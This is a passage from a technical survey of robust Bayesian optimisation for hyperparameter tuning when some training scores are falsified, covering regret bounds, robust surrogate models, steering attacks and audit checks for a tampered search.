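The new corruption term, $C\gamma_T^{3/2}$, is smaller than the old one, $C\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, only when $\gamma_T$ is below $\sqrt{T}$. With the squared exponential kernel, which assumes very smooth functions, $\gamma_T$ grows only as a power of $\log T$, so this holds for any long enough search. The new term is then $C(\log T)^{3d/2}$ for $d$ hyperparameters.

For the rougher Matérn kernels, the answer depends on the smoothness parameter $\nu$ and on $d$. The next table gives the power of $T$ in each part of the two bounds for $\nu = 2.5$, which tuning software often uses. The overall bound is uninformative if either power is 1 or more, because regret can never grow faster than $T$.

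| Hyperparameters | 2020, no attack | 2020, corruption term | 2022, no attack | 2022, corruption term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The 2022 algorithm has a clear advantage with two hyperparameters, but its guarantee is empty with ten or more, even for a small fixed budget. Realistic searches can fall in this range, since Ferreira and colleagues tuned fourteen hyperparameters in their comparison of search methods.

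### Tests against steering attacks

Bogunovic and colleagues tested both robust algorithms in the 50,000-evaluation experiments where false scores caused GP-UCB to fail. They used the four attacks described earlier, including Han and Scarlett's clipping and aggressive subtraction, and a fifth that reversed the sign of each score.

Both robust algorithms withstood all five attacks on both test functions. After 13 epochs, Phased Elimination had only one configuration left. The older algorithm has a weaker guarantee than Phased Elimination but usually had lower regret. Bogunovic and colleagues suggest that the 2020 analysis may be too pessimistic, or that the constants hidden in the newer bound may be large.

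They also tested attackers who waited until the algorithm had ruled out its first configuration. The results were similar, except that Phased Elimination ended with a slightly worse configuration in two trials.

Bogunovic and colleagues found the widening prescribed by the theorems too cautious, so they used a much smaller one in the experiments. For the 2020 algorithm, they multiplied the extra bonus by 0.1, so a budget of 50 added five standard deviations instead of 50. The experiments show that this reduced bonus can work well against the five attacks tested, but the proofs don't cover it.

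### The regret no algorithm can avoid

Bogunovic and colleagues showed in 2020 that some regret is unavoidable. Suppose the objective is one of two functions with values between −1 and 1, and every configuration is at least 0.5 below the maximum of at least one of them. For the first $C$ runs, the attacker makes every score zero, changing each by at most 1. These scores don't show which function is the true one, and each run adds at least 0.5 to the regret under one function or the other, so the total regret under at least one of them is at least $C/4$.

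Cai and Scarlett (2020), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved stronger limits for deterministic algorithms, even when these know $C$ and the scores contain no noise. For the squared exponential kernel, regret must be at least of order $C(\log T)^{d/2}$. For Matérn kernels, it must be at least of order

$$C^{\nu/(d+\nu)}\,T^{d/(d+\nu)}.$$

A rough calculation helps explain these results. Suppose a peak of height $h$ could be in any of $M$ places. The attacker hides it by subtracting $h$ whenever the search visits it, so the search has to visit every place about $C/h$ times to exhaust the attacker's budget. That takes about $MC/h$ runs, nearly all of which miss the peak and have a regret of about $h$, so the total regret is about $MC$. $M is larger for a rougher function, which can have narrower peaks in more places.

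For the squared exponential kernel, Bogunovic and colleagues call their 2022 bound near-optimal because it differs from the lower bound only by powers of $\log T$. The difference can still be large, because in the corruption term it is a factor of $(\log T)^d$, which for 100 runs is about 21 with two hyperparameters and about two billion with fourteen.

### Not knowing the budget

A team rarely knows $C$. If its estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the team wastes runs on exploration. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares regret with and without knowledge of $C$, for $K$ unrelated options and an attacker who sees each choice before acting. Regret can be as low as about $\sqrt{KT} + KC$ if the learner knows $C$, but the bound for the paper's algorithm rises to about $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$ if it doesn't.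 When $C = 10$, the last term increases from $10K$ to $100K$.

They also show that the square is unavoidable for any algorithm whose regret without an attack grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and whose bound adds a power of $C$, because an efficient learner takes less manipulation to steer. If an algorithm's regret without an attack is $R_T$, a budget of about $R_T$ is enough to make its regret grow linearly with $T$. An algorithm that knows $C$ can resist by continuing to test options that look bad, but this also raises its regret when there is no attack.

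This result applies to unrelated options, not Gaussian processes. Bogunovic and colleagues expect they could extend Phased Elimination to an unknown budget, but they didn't prove it. Their 2020 method handles an unknown budget, but only against an attacker who can't see which configuration the algorithm has drawn.

### Attackers who cannot react to the configuration

Sometimes the amount by which a score is falsified doesn't depend on the configuration. In the federated example, the dishonest hospital might lower the average by 0.05 for every network. Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, study this kind of attacker. The bias may change from run to run and depend on past scores, but the attacker has to choose it without knowing the current configuration.

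Their remedy is to estimate differences between configurations rather than individual scores. In one version, the search runs two configurations in random order and subtracts one score from the other. If their true accuracies are 0.94 and 0.93 and both scores are 0.05 too low, the scores still differ by 0.01. If the bias changes between the two runs, the random order makes the error equally likely to favour either configuration, so it averages out over repeated comparisons.

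The other version needs only one run per comparison. The search flips a coin to choose which of the two configurations to run, doubles its score and, if it chose the second, changes the sign. After subtracting 0.90 from both accuracies, this gives either +0.08 or −0.06, which average to the correct difference of 0.01. But each result is 0.07 away from that average, so it would take about 200 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.005. The two-run version is therefore more practical when the bias is fairly steady.

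Kirschner and Krause combine these comparisons with a Gaussian process. Their search compares the configuration currently estimated to be best with a challenger, chosen by weighing the likely regret against the information gained. Average regret shrinks towards zero even if every score is false. The regret bound depends on the largest bias in a single run or, in the two-run version, on the largest change in bias between the paired runs. The team has to know a limit on that amount, but the total falsification can grow without limit.

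In an experiment on a two-dimensional function, Kirschner and Krause simulated an instrument that keeps recalibrating itself. GP-UCB did as well as the two-run version. When they replaced the recalibration with a steadily growing drift, GP-UCB and the one-run version failed, while the two-run version was unaffected.

This protection disappears if the attacker can favour particular configurations. Someone who edits the log can add 0.02 to one network's score and leave another's unchanged, and randomising the order does not remove the false difference.

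### Newer results, mostly for linear bandits

Research since 2022 has made more progress on linear bandits, in which $d$ numbers describe each option and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. Against an attacker who sees each choice, the best possible regret is about $d\sqrt{T} + dC$. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that the second term falls to $\sqrt{d}\,C_\infty$ if the attacker must commit to the corruption before seeing the algorithm's choice, where $C_\infty$ is the sum over rounds of the largest corruption planned for any option. Only an algorithm that chooses at random can achieve this, since an attacker can predict a deterministic one.

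Two papers from 2026 extend the linear results:

- Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, achieve $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ even when the true rewards change adversarially from round to round. With a continuous range of options, their method takes too much computation to be practical.
- Kim, Lee and Yun (2026), in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, allow the reward to be a curved function of the weighted sum. Their algorithm gives less weight to scores for options it is still uncertain about, since a false score does most harm there, and it never has to identify which scores are false.

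Both results require a known $C$ for their main guarantees. Neither result carries over directly to tuning, because accuracy is not a weighted sum of the learning rate and weight decay. For Gaussian processes with a limit on the total falsification, the 2022 bound still seems to be the best published against an attacker who sees each configuration.

In a related kernel-based result, *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits*, Iwazaki (2026) lets the objective itself change in every round and proves regret of about $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ compared with the best fixed configuration. The learner chooses configurations at random, gradually favouring those with high estimated total scores. Iwazaki treats falsified scores as a separate problem, but the result can be extended to them if the attacker has to commit first and each round's false objective is as smooth as the algorithm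 assumes. The regrets measured on the false and true scores then differ by at most twice the summed corruption, so for noiseless scores the true regret is at most about $\sqrt{T\gamma_T} + 2C_\infty$, even if the algorithm doesn't know the budget. A sudden change to one configuration's score would not meet the smoothness condition.

### Fifty runs instead of fifty thousand

For the image classifier, even a small budget can make these guarantees useless. Suppose $T = 100$ and $\gamma_T = 5$. Each unit of $C$ is a total falsification of 0.02 in accuracy. With the constants from the 2020 proof, each unit raises the bound on the average loss of accuracy by 0.018. A budget of five units raises it by 0.09, far more than the usual difference between good configurations. One crash that the software records as zero accuracy instead of 0.92 uses 46 units.

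Phased Elimination needs even longer searches. If $\gamma_T$ is 5 and $\eta$ is 2, its prescribed widening is smaller than the 2020 algorithm's only in epochs of more than about 208 planned runs. The first such epoch has 256 and starts after at least 254 runs. Each repeat is also a full training run, so a team limited to 50 runs that repeats each configuration ten times can test only five configurations.

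All these bounds are for cumulative regret, so the team can't use them to decide which configuration to keep. Phased Elimination helps because it ends with a short list of configurations it has not eliminated.

### When every score is false

A poisoned validation set breaks the assumption behind a summed budget. Suppose an attacker relabels 50 of the 5,000 validation photographs, lowering a good configuration's score by 0.01. Each run of that configuration then uses half a unit of the budget, so 100 runs use 50 units. $C$ then grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the regret that no algorithm can avoid.

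Repeating runs doesn't correct such a constant error, and Phased Elimination may make matters worse. As its bounds narrow, it can permanently discard the best configuration because of many consistent but false scores. A limit on the number of false scores, which Ezzerg and colleagues use instead, also fails if the altered photographs affect every run.

A limit on each score is more useful here than a limit on the total. As noted earlier, an attacker who alters 1% of the validation photographs can reduce accuracy by at most two percentage points, however long the search runs and even without a robust algorithm.

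Even a search with no regret can select a model with a backdoor, because regret measures only the objective. If the two best configurations have the same accuracy, an attacker can make the team keep the one with the stronger backdoor without causing any regret. To extend the guarantee to the backdoor, the team would have to include a measurement of it in the objective, which it can do only for a trigger it knows how to test. The limit on falsification would then also have to cover changes to that measurement.

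## What can be guaranteed when a few scores may be wildly false?

A limit on total falsification describes sabotage by crashing poorly, because one crash can exceed the whole limit. If the attacker can change only a few scores, the search still has many unaltered ones, and an extreme false score should stand out among them. Statisticians have long used this idea to deal with outliers. Ezzerg and colleagues used it to derive a regret guarantee for Bayesian optimisation that holds however large the false scores are.

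### Heavy tails and discarded runs

An ordinary Gaussian process assumes that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. An error of at least ten standard deviations then has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, so the surrogate's predictions shift towards an extreme score instead of treating it as an error. Under a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, an error of at least ten times the scale has a probability of about 1 in 1,800, and the surrogate's predictions can stay nearly unchanged. Anthony O'Hagan showed in 1979 that a Student-t model can reject $m$ arbitrarily extreme outliers if it has at least $2m$ observations in total.

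A surrogate with Student-t errors has no exact formula for its predictions, so the software has to approximate them. In *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression*, Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) report that fitting a dataset of 506 house prices took 31 seconds with Student-t errors and 2 seconds with normal ones. The extra time hardly matters when each training run takes hours, but the accuracy of the approximation does matter. Martinez-Cantin and colleagues tried a more elaborate approximation that often converged to a wrong answer, probably because a search produces so few data points.

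One method uses a Student-t surrogate only to find outliers. After the first ten steps, and at every second step from then on, it fits the surrogate to all the scores and sets aside those in the outer tails of the surrogate's predictions. An ordinary Gaussian process with expected improvement then uses the remaining scores to choose the next configuration. Because each filtering step includes every score, a run set aside early can be restored if later data supports it. If the filter sets aside more than half of the scores, the method treats the filter as having failed and uses them all. Filtering at every step worked less well because, when the filter wrongly removed the latest run, the search tended to choose the same configuration again.

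On random functions of eight variables with 10% or 20% false scores, this method did almost as well as a search with no false scores. Keeping the outliers and fitting a Student-t surrogate did worse than removing them. Martinez-Cantin and colleagues also tuned small networks while sabotaging some runs, such as by training on only 100 to 1,000 images. The method worked well with 10% of runs sabotaged, but its results got worse at 20%. In all these tests, the runs that went wrong were chosen at random. The method has no regret bound.

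### A surrogate that discounts extreme scores

Altamirano and colleagues found a way to resist outliers and keep exact formulas. Their robust conjugate Gaussian process (RCGP) gives each score a weight $w_i$ that depends on the score itself. The predictions and uncertainties become

$$\mu_t^R(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top}\left(\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\mathbf{J}_w\right)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}_t - \mathbf{m}_w),$$

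$$\sigma_t^R(x)^2 = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top}\left(\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\mathbf{J}_w\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

$\mathbf{J}_w$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/(2w_i^2)$, each of which multiplies the noise variance of one score. The vector $\mathbf{m}_w$ shifts each score by a small amount. When every score has full weight, $\mathbf{J}_w$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{m}_w$ is zero and the formulas are those of an ordinary Gaussian process.

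Unlike in an ordinary Gaussian process, a surprising score reduces uncertainty less than an expected one, so the search is more likely to return to the settings that produced it. Altamirano and colleagues also prove that one false score has bounded influence if the weights fall fast enough as scores become more surprising.

Their own weight starts to fall as soon as a score differs from the expected value, so honest scores lose some influence too. Ezzerg and colleagues added a plateau:

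$$w(x,y) = \begin{cases} W & \text{if } |y-g(x)| \le L,\\[4pt] W\left(1+\dfrac{(|y-g(x)|-L)^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1/2} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here the centre $g(x)$ is the score expected at $x$, and $|y-g(x)|$ is the residual. Every score within the threshold $L$ of the centre gets the full weight, $W=\sigma_{\text{noise}}/\sqrt{2}$. Beyond $L$, the scale $c$ sets how fast the weight falls.

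Suppose the threshold is 2, the scale is 1 and a score has a residual of 5. The residual is 3 beyond the threshold, so the score's relative weight is $1/\sqrt{1+3^2} = 0.316$. The multiplier in $\mathbf{J}_w$ is the inverse square of this weight, so the score counts as if its noise variance were ten times larger. The method also shifts the score by 0.6 times the noise variance. Altamirano and colleagues describe this shift as shrinkage towards the centre, but the sign in their formula means it moves the score slightly away from the centre. With the classifier's noise variance of 0.01, a score of 5 becomes 5.006, which makes no practical difference.

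The next table applies this weight to the classifier, where one unit is 0.02 of accuracy and the centre is 0.90. The team has a single run, which the attacker falsifies, and the neighbouring configuration has a correlation of 0.8 with that run.

| Recorded accuracy | Noise variance multiplied by | Neighbour's prediction, ordinary | Neighbour's prediction, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 1 | −1.58 | −1.58 |
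| 0.80 | 10 | −3.96 | −3.64 |
| 0.70 | 65 | −7.92 | −4.85 |
| 0 | 1,850 | −35.6 | −1.85 |
| −2 | 20,450 | −115 | −0.56 |

The most extreme score does the least harm. With a bonus of two standard deviations, the neighbour's upper bound after a crash recorded as −2 is 1.43, not far below the 2.00 of unexplored space. A false accuracy of about 0.70 does the most harm. Multiplying a noise variance of 0.01 by 65 still leaves it below the prior variance of 1, so the surrogate gives the false score a lot of influence. The protection starts sooner when honest scores are noisier.

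Rescaling can weaken the protection, because the software divides all scores by their standard deviation, which a false score inflates. After ten correctly scored runs, one crash can lie at most 3.0 standard deviations from the mean, however bad its recorded score. With the suggested threshold of 1.96 and scale of 1, the surrogate only about doubles the crash's noise variance. Among 100 runs, a lone crash can lie 9.9 standard deviations from the mean, which multiplies its noise variance by 64.

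### Fixed and adaptive centres

RCGP-UCB, the search that Ezzerg and colleagues built on this surrogate, has two versions. The fixed-centre version measures every residual from the prior mean, which an attacker can't move but which may be far from the true scores. Altamirano and colleagues illustrate this problem using stock prices from 17 April 2013, when a false tweet about explosions at the White House briefly sent the market down. Their surrogate correctly discounted the crash but also discounted valid prices from early that morning, because they were far from the day's average.

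The fixed-centre theory avoids such mistakes by making the threshold large enough to contain every likely honest score. For some classifiers, this removes most of the protection. If a high learning rate can produce an honest accuracy score of 0.10, the threshold must be at least 40 units, so a false score of 0.10 for an excellent configuration also gets full weight.

With a narrower threshold, the surrogate would discount genuine failures as well as false scores. This could waste runs, because the search needs data on which learning rates make training diverge. But discounting genuine failures can also help, since a few sudden ones can distort a smooth surrogate more than they inform it. When Martinez-Cantin and colleagues tuned a walking robot, their filter set aside some genuine falls, and the search did slightly better than a standard search with no false scores.

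If the centre were instead the surrogate's latest prediction, an attacker could exploit it. Suppose false low scores pull the prediction for a good configuration down to −3. An honest score of +1 then has a residual of 4, and with a threshold of 2 the surrogate multiplies that score's noise variance by five, discounting the evidence that would correct the false scores.

The adaptive version, Anchor-Adapt, therefore fits two robust surrogates. The first, the anchor, keeps its centre at the prior mean. The second uses the anchor's predictions as its centre and chooses the configurations. False scores can move the anchor's predictions only by a bounded amount, and the second surrogate's threshold is wide enough to allow for that shift. The wider threshold also lets false scores have more influence, so this version has the weaker guarantee.

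### How many false scores the theorems allow

If the plateau contains all the honest scores, $T_c$ false scores can move the robust prediction at $x$ by at most $C_w\sqrt{T_c}$ standard deviations from the prediction based on honest scores alone. The constant $C_w$ grows with the threshold. The search adds this amount to its bonus:

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\ \mu_{t-1}^R(x) + \left(\sqrt{\beta_t} + C_w\sqrt{T_c}\right)\Psi(T_c)\,\sigma_{t-1}^R(x).$$

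The proof uses a standard deviation computed from the honest scores alone, but the team doesn't know which scores are honest. The factor $\Psi(T_c)$ corrects for using the robust surrogate's uncertainty instead. If $T_c$ is zero, the factor equals 1 and both versions have the ordinary GP-UCB bound, of order $\sqrt{T\beta_T\gamma_T}$. Ezzerg and colleagues call this zero-cost robustness.

With false scores, the fixed-centre version's regret is at most of order

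$$\Psi(T_c)\left(1+\sqrt{T_c}\right)\sqrt{\beta_T\,T\,(\gamma_T+T_c)},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. For the squared exponential kernel, this grows like $T_c^2\sqrt{T}$. Average regret therefore shrinks towards zero if the number of false scores grows more slowly than $T^{1/4}$. The corresponding bound for Anchor-Adapt grows like $T_c^{7/2}\sqrt{T}$, which requires growth slower than $T^{1/7}$.

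For 100 runs, $T^{1/4}$ is about 3 and $T^{1/7}$ about 2. The bounds describe growth and leave out constants, so we can't conclude that a search of 100 runs withstands three false scores. In the classifier example, the constants are very large. With a threshold of 2 and a scale of 1, $C_w$ is at least 22 and $\Psi(1)$ is about 100. Allowing for a single false score would raise a bonus of 5.4 standard deviations to about 2,800, and the search would try whichever settings are most uncertain. With a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.01, the bonus would be about 15.

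Rougher functions make the conditions stricter. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness 2.5 and a limit on the objective's RKHS norm, the fixed-centre version tolerates growth slower than $T^{1/7}$ for two hyperparameters. For five or more hyperparameters, the theorem gives no useful bound, even without an attack.

Ezzerg and colleagues think the factor $\Psi$ reflects a weakness in the proof. If the search could observe the uncertainty from honest scores alone, the limits for the squared exponential kernel would improve to $T^{1/2}$ and $T^{1/3}$, or about 10 and 5 for 100 runs. In their experiments, they used the robust surrogate's uncertainty directly and estimated $T_c$ by counting the scores outside the plateau, though setting $T_c$ to zero also worked well. The experiments therefore test a much less cautious search than the one in the theorems.

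### Tests with sabotaged runs

In each experiment, the attacker could falsify about $T^{1/3}$ scores, more than the theorems cover, and did so as early as possible. Ezzerg and colleagues repeated every search ten times and compared RCGP-UCB with GP-UCB, a search based on a Student-t process, and the outlier-removal method of Martinez-Cantin and colleagues.

The first test used the Forrester function, a standard curve in one variable, with an attacker who knew where the optimum was. Anchor-Adapt kept regret low throughout, while GP-UCB and the Student-t process did worse. Outlier removal also did well, and in some runs with extremely large false scores it beat Anchor-Adapt. Outlier removal gives an outlier no weight, whereas the robust surrogate always gives it some.

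That advantage becomes a disadvantage when the method removes a genuine score. Without an attack, both versions of RCGP-UCB had almost the same regret as GP-UCB, while outlier removal had slightly higher regret.

The second test was the CIFAR-10 search over learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and weight decays from 0.000001 to 0.01. Each of the 140 steps trained a ResNet for four epochs. Simulated crashes often drove standard Bayesian optimisation away from the best regions, but they had little effect on RCGP-UCB and outlier removal, which both kept exploring good configurations.

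This is the most direct evidence that robust surrogates help with hyperparameter tuning, but the attack was easy to recognise. Accuracy can't be negative, so a one-line rule could have found every crash recorded as −2. A crash recorded as 0.10 would be harder to distinguish from a genuinely low score. The attacker also didn't target good configurations.

The third test tuned 36 parameters of a controller for a simulated lunar lander. Over 300 steps, the attacker reported a reward of −1,000 about seven times. No method had settled by the end, but RCGP-UCB had lower regret than GP-UCB. Outlier removal and the Student-t process did worse than GP-UCB, which had no protection. Ezzerg and colleagues suspect that outlier removal discarded many genuine scores. Simple removal looks competitive for a search over two hyperparameters, but this result is a reason for caution when tuning a dozen or more.

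The robust surrogate doesn't define a valid probability for the recorded scores, so Ezzerg and colleagues couldn't fit the length-scale and noise variance in the usual way. Instead, they chose the values with which the surrogate best predicted each score from the others, giving less weight to extreme scores.

### Tempered and q-exponential surrogates

Two methods from 2026 make the surrogate less confident without identifying suspicious scores. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) divides the noise variance by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which reduces the influence of every score alike. Its schedule lowers $\alpha$ when past prediction errors exceed what the surrogate's uncertainty implied.

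Li and Luo tested the tempered search on 61 problems with five repeats each. With expected improvement and normal noise, it ended with lower regret on 39 problems and higher regret on 17. When a tenth of the errors came from a distribution five times wider, its regret was lower on 37 and higher on 22, but with Student-t noise it was lower on 28 and higher on 31. Li and Luo conclude that tempering corrects overconfidence but does not replace a heavy-tailed error model. Their regret bound covers only a fixed $\alpha$ and noise without heavy tails, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker.

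A rough calculation shows why tempering is a weak defence against crashes. Suppose one run in fifty crashes and its score differs from the surrogate's prediction by 45 units, while the average predicted variance, including noise, is 0.1. The schedule would set $\alpha$ to about 0.05 and multiply the noise variance by 20, from 0.01 to 0.2. The surrogate would still predict about −30 for a configuration close to the crash with no other runs nearby, and every honest score would lose influence too.

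*Robust Bayesian Optimization with Q-Exponential Surrogates* (Suwandi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Gaussian process's formulas for the prediction and its uncertainty but assumes heavier tails around the prediction. A parameter $q$ controls the tails, and $q=2$ gives the normal distribution. Lower values increase the exploration bonus. For the fifty-run search considered earlier, the prescribed multiplier rises from 5.4 at $q=2$ to 9.4 at $q=1.5$ and 29 at $q=1$.

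They tuned two signal-processing systems. Both tests had random bursts of extreme noise, and the first used 100 evaluations. The results are in decibels, and higher is better.

| Method | Beamformer, clean | Beamformer, outliers | Adaptive filter, clean | Adaptive filter, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB | 7.71 | 6.96 | 30.4 | 13.9 |
| GP-UCB with truncated scores | 7.79 | 7.28 | 30.3 | 14.7 |
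| q-exponential UCB, $q=1.5$ | 7.88 | 8.02 | 30.6 | 15.9 |
| q-exponential UCB, $q=0.5$ | 6.79 | 7.01 | 28.4 | 13.8 |

A moderate value of $q$ beat the best rival by about 0.7 decibels on the beamformer and 1.2 on the filter, but $q=0.5$ made the search explore too much. Part of the gain may come from fitting the kernel's settings, where the heavier tails reduce the effect of isolated spikes. Once those settings are fixed, a false score moves the prediction as far as it would in an ordinary Gaussian process. The regret bound assumes that the heavier tails correctly describe the uncertainty about the objective, and it gives no guarantee against an attacker because it doesn't model one.

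### False scores that look ordinary

A steering attack can work without extreme scores. In the clipping example, the attacker reports a configuration with a true accuracy of 0.95 as 0.88, which replaces +2.5 with −1 on the surrogate's scale. With the centre at 0 and a threshold of 2, the false score gets full weight, while an honest 0.95 would exceed the threshold and have its noise variance raised by a quarter.

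If every score lies inside the plateau, the robust surrogate is identical to an ordinary Gaussian process. A search that estimates $T_c$ by counting scores outside the plateau would then estimate zero and behave exactly like GP-UCB. An attacker who keeps every false score inside the plateau can therefore steer the search as Han and Scarlett steered GP-UCB.

The theorems cover small falsifications if there are few enough of them, but the protection then comes from the wider bonus, not the weights. The clipping example needed fifteen false scores in 100 runs, and $T^{1/4}$ doesn't reach fifteen until a search has about 50,000 runs.

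Removing outliers doesn't help either, and can make matters worse. If the attacker falsifies three of four runs around a good configuration and makes the false scores agree with each other, the fourth, genuine score looks like the outlier and is removed. O'Hagan's condition, that at least half of the scores are genuine, may hold for the search as a whole but fail in the region around that configuration.

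A limit on the total corruption suits small falsifications better. In 2020, Bogunovic and colleagues illustrated the problem with an attacker who lowered scores near the maximum by a third of the maximum's height until the changes totalled 3.5. Their wider bonus allows for this total whether or not any single score looks strange. In the version of the model that Cai and Scarlett analysed, each corruption must also stay below a constant, which by itself rules out an infinite one.

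The two kinds of limit compare as follows for a search of 100 runs, with one unit again equal to 0.02 of accuracy.

| Attack | Summed size, in units | Number of false scores |
|---|---|---|
| One good run recorded as zero accuracy | 46 | 1 |
| Fifteen good scores lowered by 0.07 | 52.5 | 15 |
| Every score lowered by 0.01 through altered validation data | 50 | 100 |

All three totals are far too large for a useful bound on 100 runs. In a search of 50,000 runs, a fixed total of about 50 would matter much less, so a guarantee based on the total could cover the first two attacks if the attacker did nothing more. A limit on the number of false scores distinguishes the crash from the other two attacks.

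An attacker can also combine the methods, crashing a few good runs and slightly lowering many others. The crashes exceed the limit on total size, and the small changes exceed the limit on number. A search could perhaps use the plateau weight to limit the effect of the crashes and a wider bonus to allow for the small changes, but none of these papers proves a bound for that combination.

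## Which checks would expose a tampered search?

A new measurement can expose a false score that looks too ordinary for a robust search algorithm to detect. Suppose the team has finished a 100-run search for the image classifier and wants to check the search for tampering. The table lists the main checks and how many extra training runs each would need.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Extra runs |
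|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run the winner | A false high score | False low scores, altered validation data | 1 to 4 |
| Re-run a random sample | Large one-off errors in either direction | Altered validation data, often a lone false score | 20 |
| Re-score saved networks on separate data | Forged scores, altered validation data | Sabotaged training | 0 |
| Repeat the leaders with new seeds | Winners that were merely lucky | Good configurations outside the leading group | 15 |
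| Run an independent random search | Good regions hidden by false low scores | Steering towards an equally good region | 20 to 60 |
| Protect the log | Scores edited or deleted later | Scores that were false from the start | 0 |
| Test for other behaviour | Whatever the test measures | Behaviour nobody thought to test | Usually 0 |

### Re-running the winner and a random sample

If an attacker recorded a network's accuracy as 0.96 when it was really 0.88, a single new run reveals the difference. A small drop is normal even without tampering. When ten configurations are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.002, the highest score is on average 0.003 too high, so the winner usually does slightly worse the second time.

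Re-running the winning configuration can't reveal false low scores given to the others. In the clipping example, it would confirm the winner's genuine accuracy of 0.90 but miss the losing configuration whose true accuracy is 0.95.

The team therefore has to re-run some losers too. If 5 of the 100 scores are false and the team re-runs 20 configurations chosen at random, the probability of missing all five is

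$$\frac{80\cdot 79\cdot 78\cdot 77\cdot 76}{100\cdot 99\cdot 98\cdot 97\cdot 96}\approx 0.32.$$

The next table gives the same probability for other cases.

| Configurations re-run | 1 false score | 5 false scores | 15 false scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 58% | 18% |
| 20 | 80% | 32% | 3% |
| 45 | 55% | 5% | Below 0.01% |

The clipping example needed fifteen false scores, so a sample of 20 would almost certainly include one. A single sabotaged run would probably escape.

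These odds assume that the team recognises a false score when it re-runs one. The difference between two honest runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0028. If the team investigates every difference above 0.0085, or three standard deviations, there is about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 honest re-runs. This threshold would catch a score lowered by 0.07 but would usually miss one lowered by 0.001.

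The team is more likely to detect tampering if it chooses some of the re-runs deliberately. Crashed runs are obvious candidates, as are runs that scored far below what the surrogate predicts from their neighbours. But an attacker who can predict the choice will falsify other scores, so the team should also pick some configurations at random after the search has ended.

If the team finds a false low score, it has to correct the log and continue the search from the corrected log, not just fix the ranking. The false score influenced which configurations the search tried later.

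### Saved networks and separate data

If the team saved the trained networks, it can check their scores without retraining them. A ResNet-18 takes up about 45 megabytes, so 100 of them need only 4.5 gigabytes. A saved network should give the same answers on the same photographs, apart from rare rounding differences. A score altered by 0.001 therefore shows up as a discrepancy of five photographs, which would be lost in the noise if the team retrained the network. Only a new run can expose sabotaged training, because a crashed run leaves no finished network and a badly trained network's low score is accurate.

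Both checks fail if they repeat the original error. This would happen if they used a validation set altered in the way Petrucci and colleagues describe, or a scoring script that had been tampered with. Whoever runs the checks therefore needs their own copy of the data, their own scoring script and separately installed software.

Ordinary software checks can miss a tampered search. Rahaman and colleagues point out that package signing and reproducible builds confirm which package a team installed, but not what it does to the numbers in memory once it runs. Five malware scanners did not flag their malicious add-on.

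A private copy of the validation set helps only if someone made it before the tampering. Otherwise the team needs a second set of photographs, held by a person who doesn't run the search. Comparing scores on the two sets would easily expose a validation set full of generated images like those in MOSHI, because the ranking of good and poor networks would reverse from one set to the other.

Careful tampering is harder to detect. In the earlier example, an attacker relabelled eleven photographs and shifted the comparison between two networks by 22 correct answers. If exactly one of the networks is right on 150 photographs in each set, chance alone makes the comparison differ between the sets by about 17 answers. So the team couldn't conclude that anyone had tampered, but it could avoid the harm by using the second set to choose between the leading networks.

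Holding back a second set leaves the team fewer photographs for training and for the search. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, cite a 2018 study of 118 datasets in which a separate selection set made the chosen models perform worse on new data.

### How far honest searches overfit

The winning configuration's validation score usually exceeds its score on new data, even when nobody has tampered with the search. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) measured this gap on 64 datasets, running 100 searches of 250 evaluations per method on each. Their validation sets had at most 600 examples. With Bayesian optimisation, the winner's score was too high by an average of 3.3 percentage points on two-class problems and 2.9 points on problems with more classes. Ten-fold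 cross-validation, which averages scores over ten different splits of the data, still left a gap of 1.8 points on the four datasets where they tried it.

Part of this gap is selection luck, which also affects random search. Another part arises because Bayesian optimisation keeps returning to configurations that happened to suit the validation set. To isolate this second effect, Schröder and colleagues averaged the gap over every configuration tried at a given step. For random search, the expected average is zero at every step. For Bayesian optimisation, it grew significantly during the search on 41 of 48 classification datasets. A larger validation set reduced selection luck more than it reduced the second effect. On one dataset with 5,000 validation examples, the configurations selected by Bayesian optimisation overfitted 3.3 times as much as those selected by random search, although they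 still performed better on new data.

*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) reports little overfitting of this kind in 200-step searches, where validation and test results improved together. The two findings are compatible because the gap can grow slowly without making the final choice worse.

A search can pick a configuration that does poorly on new data even when nobody has tampered with the scores, so a disappointing winner is weak evidence of an attack. Schneider and colleagues call it overtuning when a search replaces its best configuration so far with one that has a better validation score but does worse on new data. They reanalysed published results, leaving out searches that had barely improved on their first configuration. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, while about 10% ended with a configuration that did worse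 on new data than the first one they had tried.

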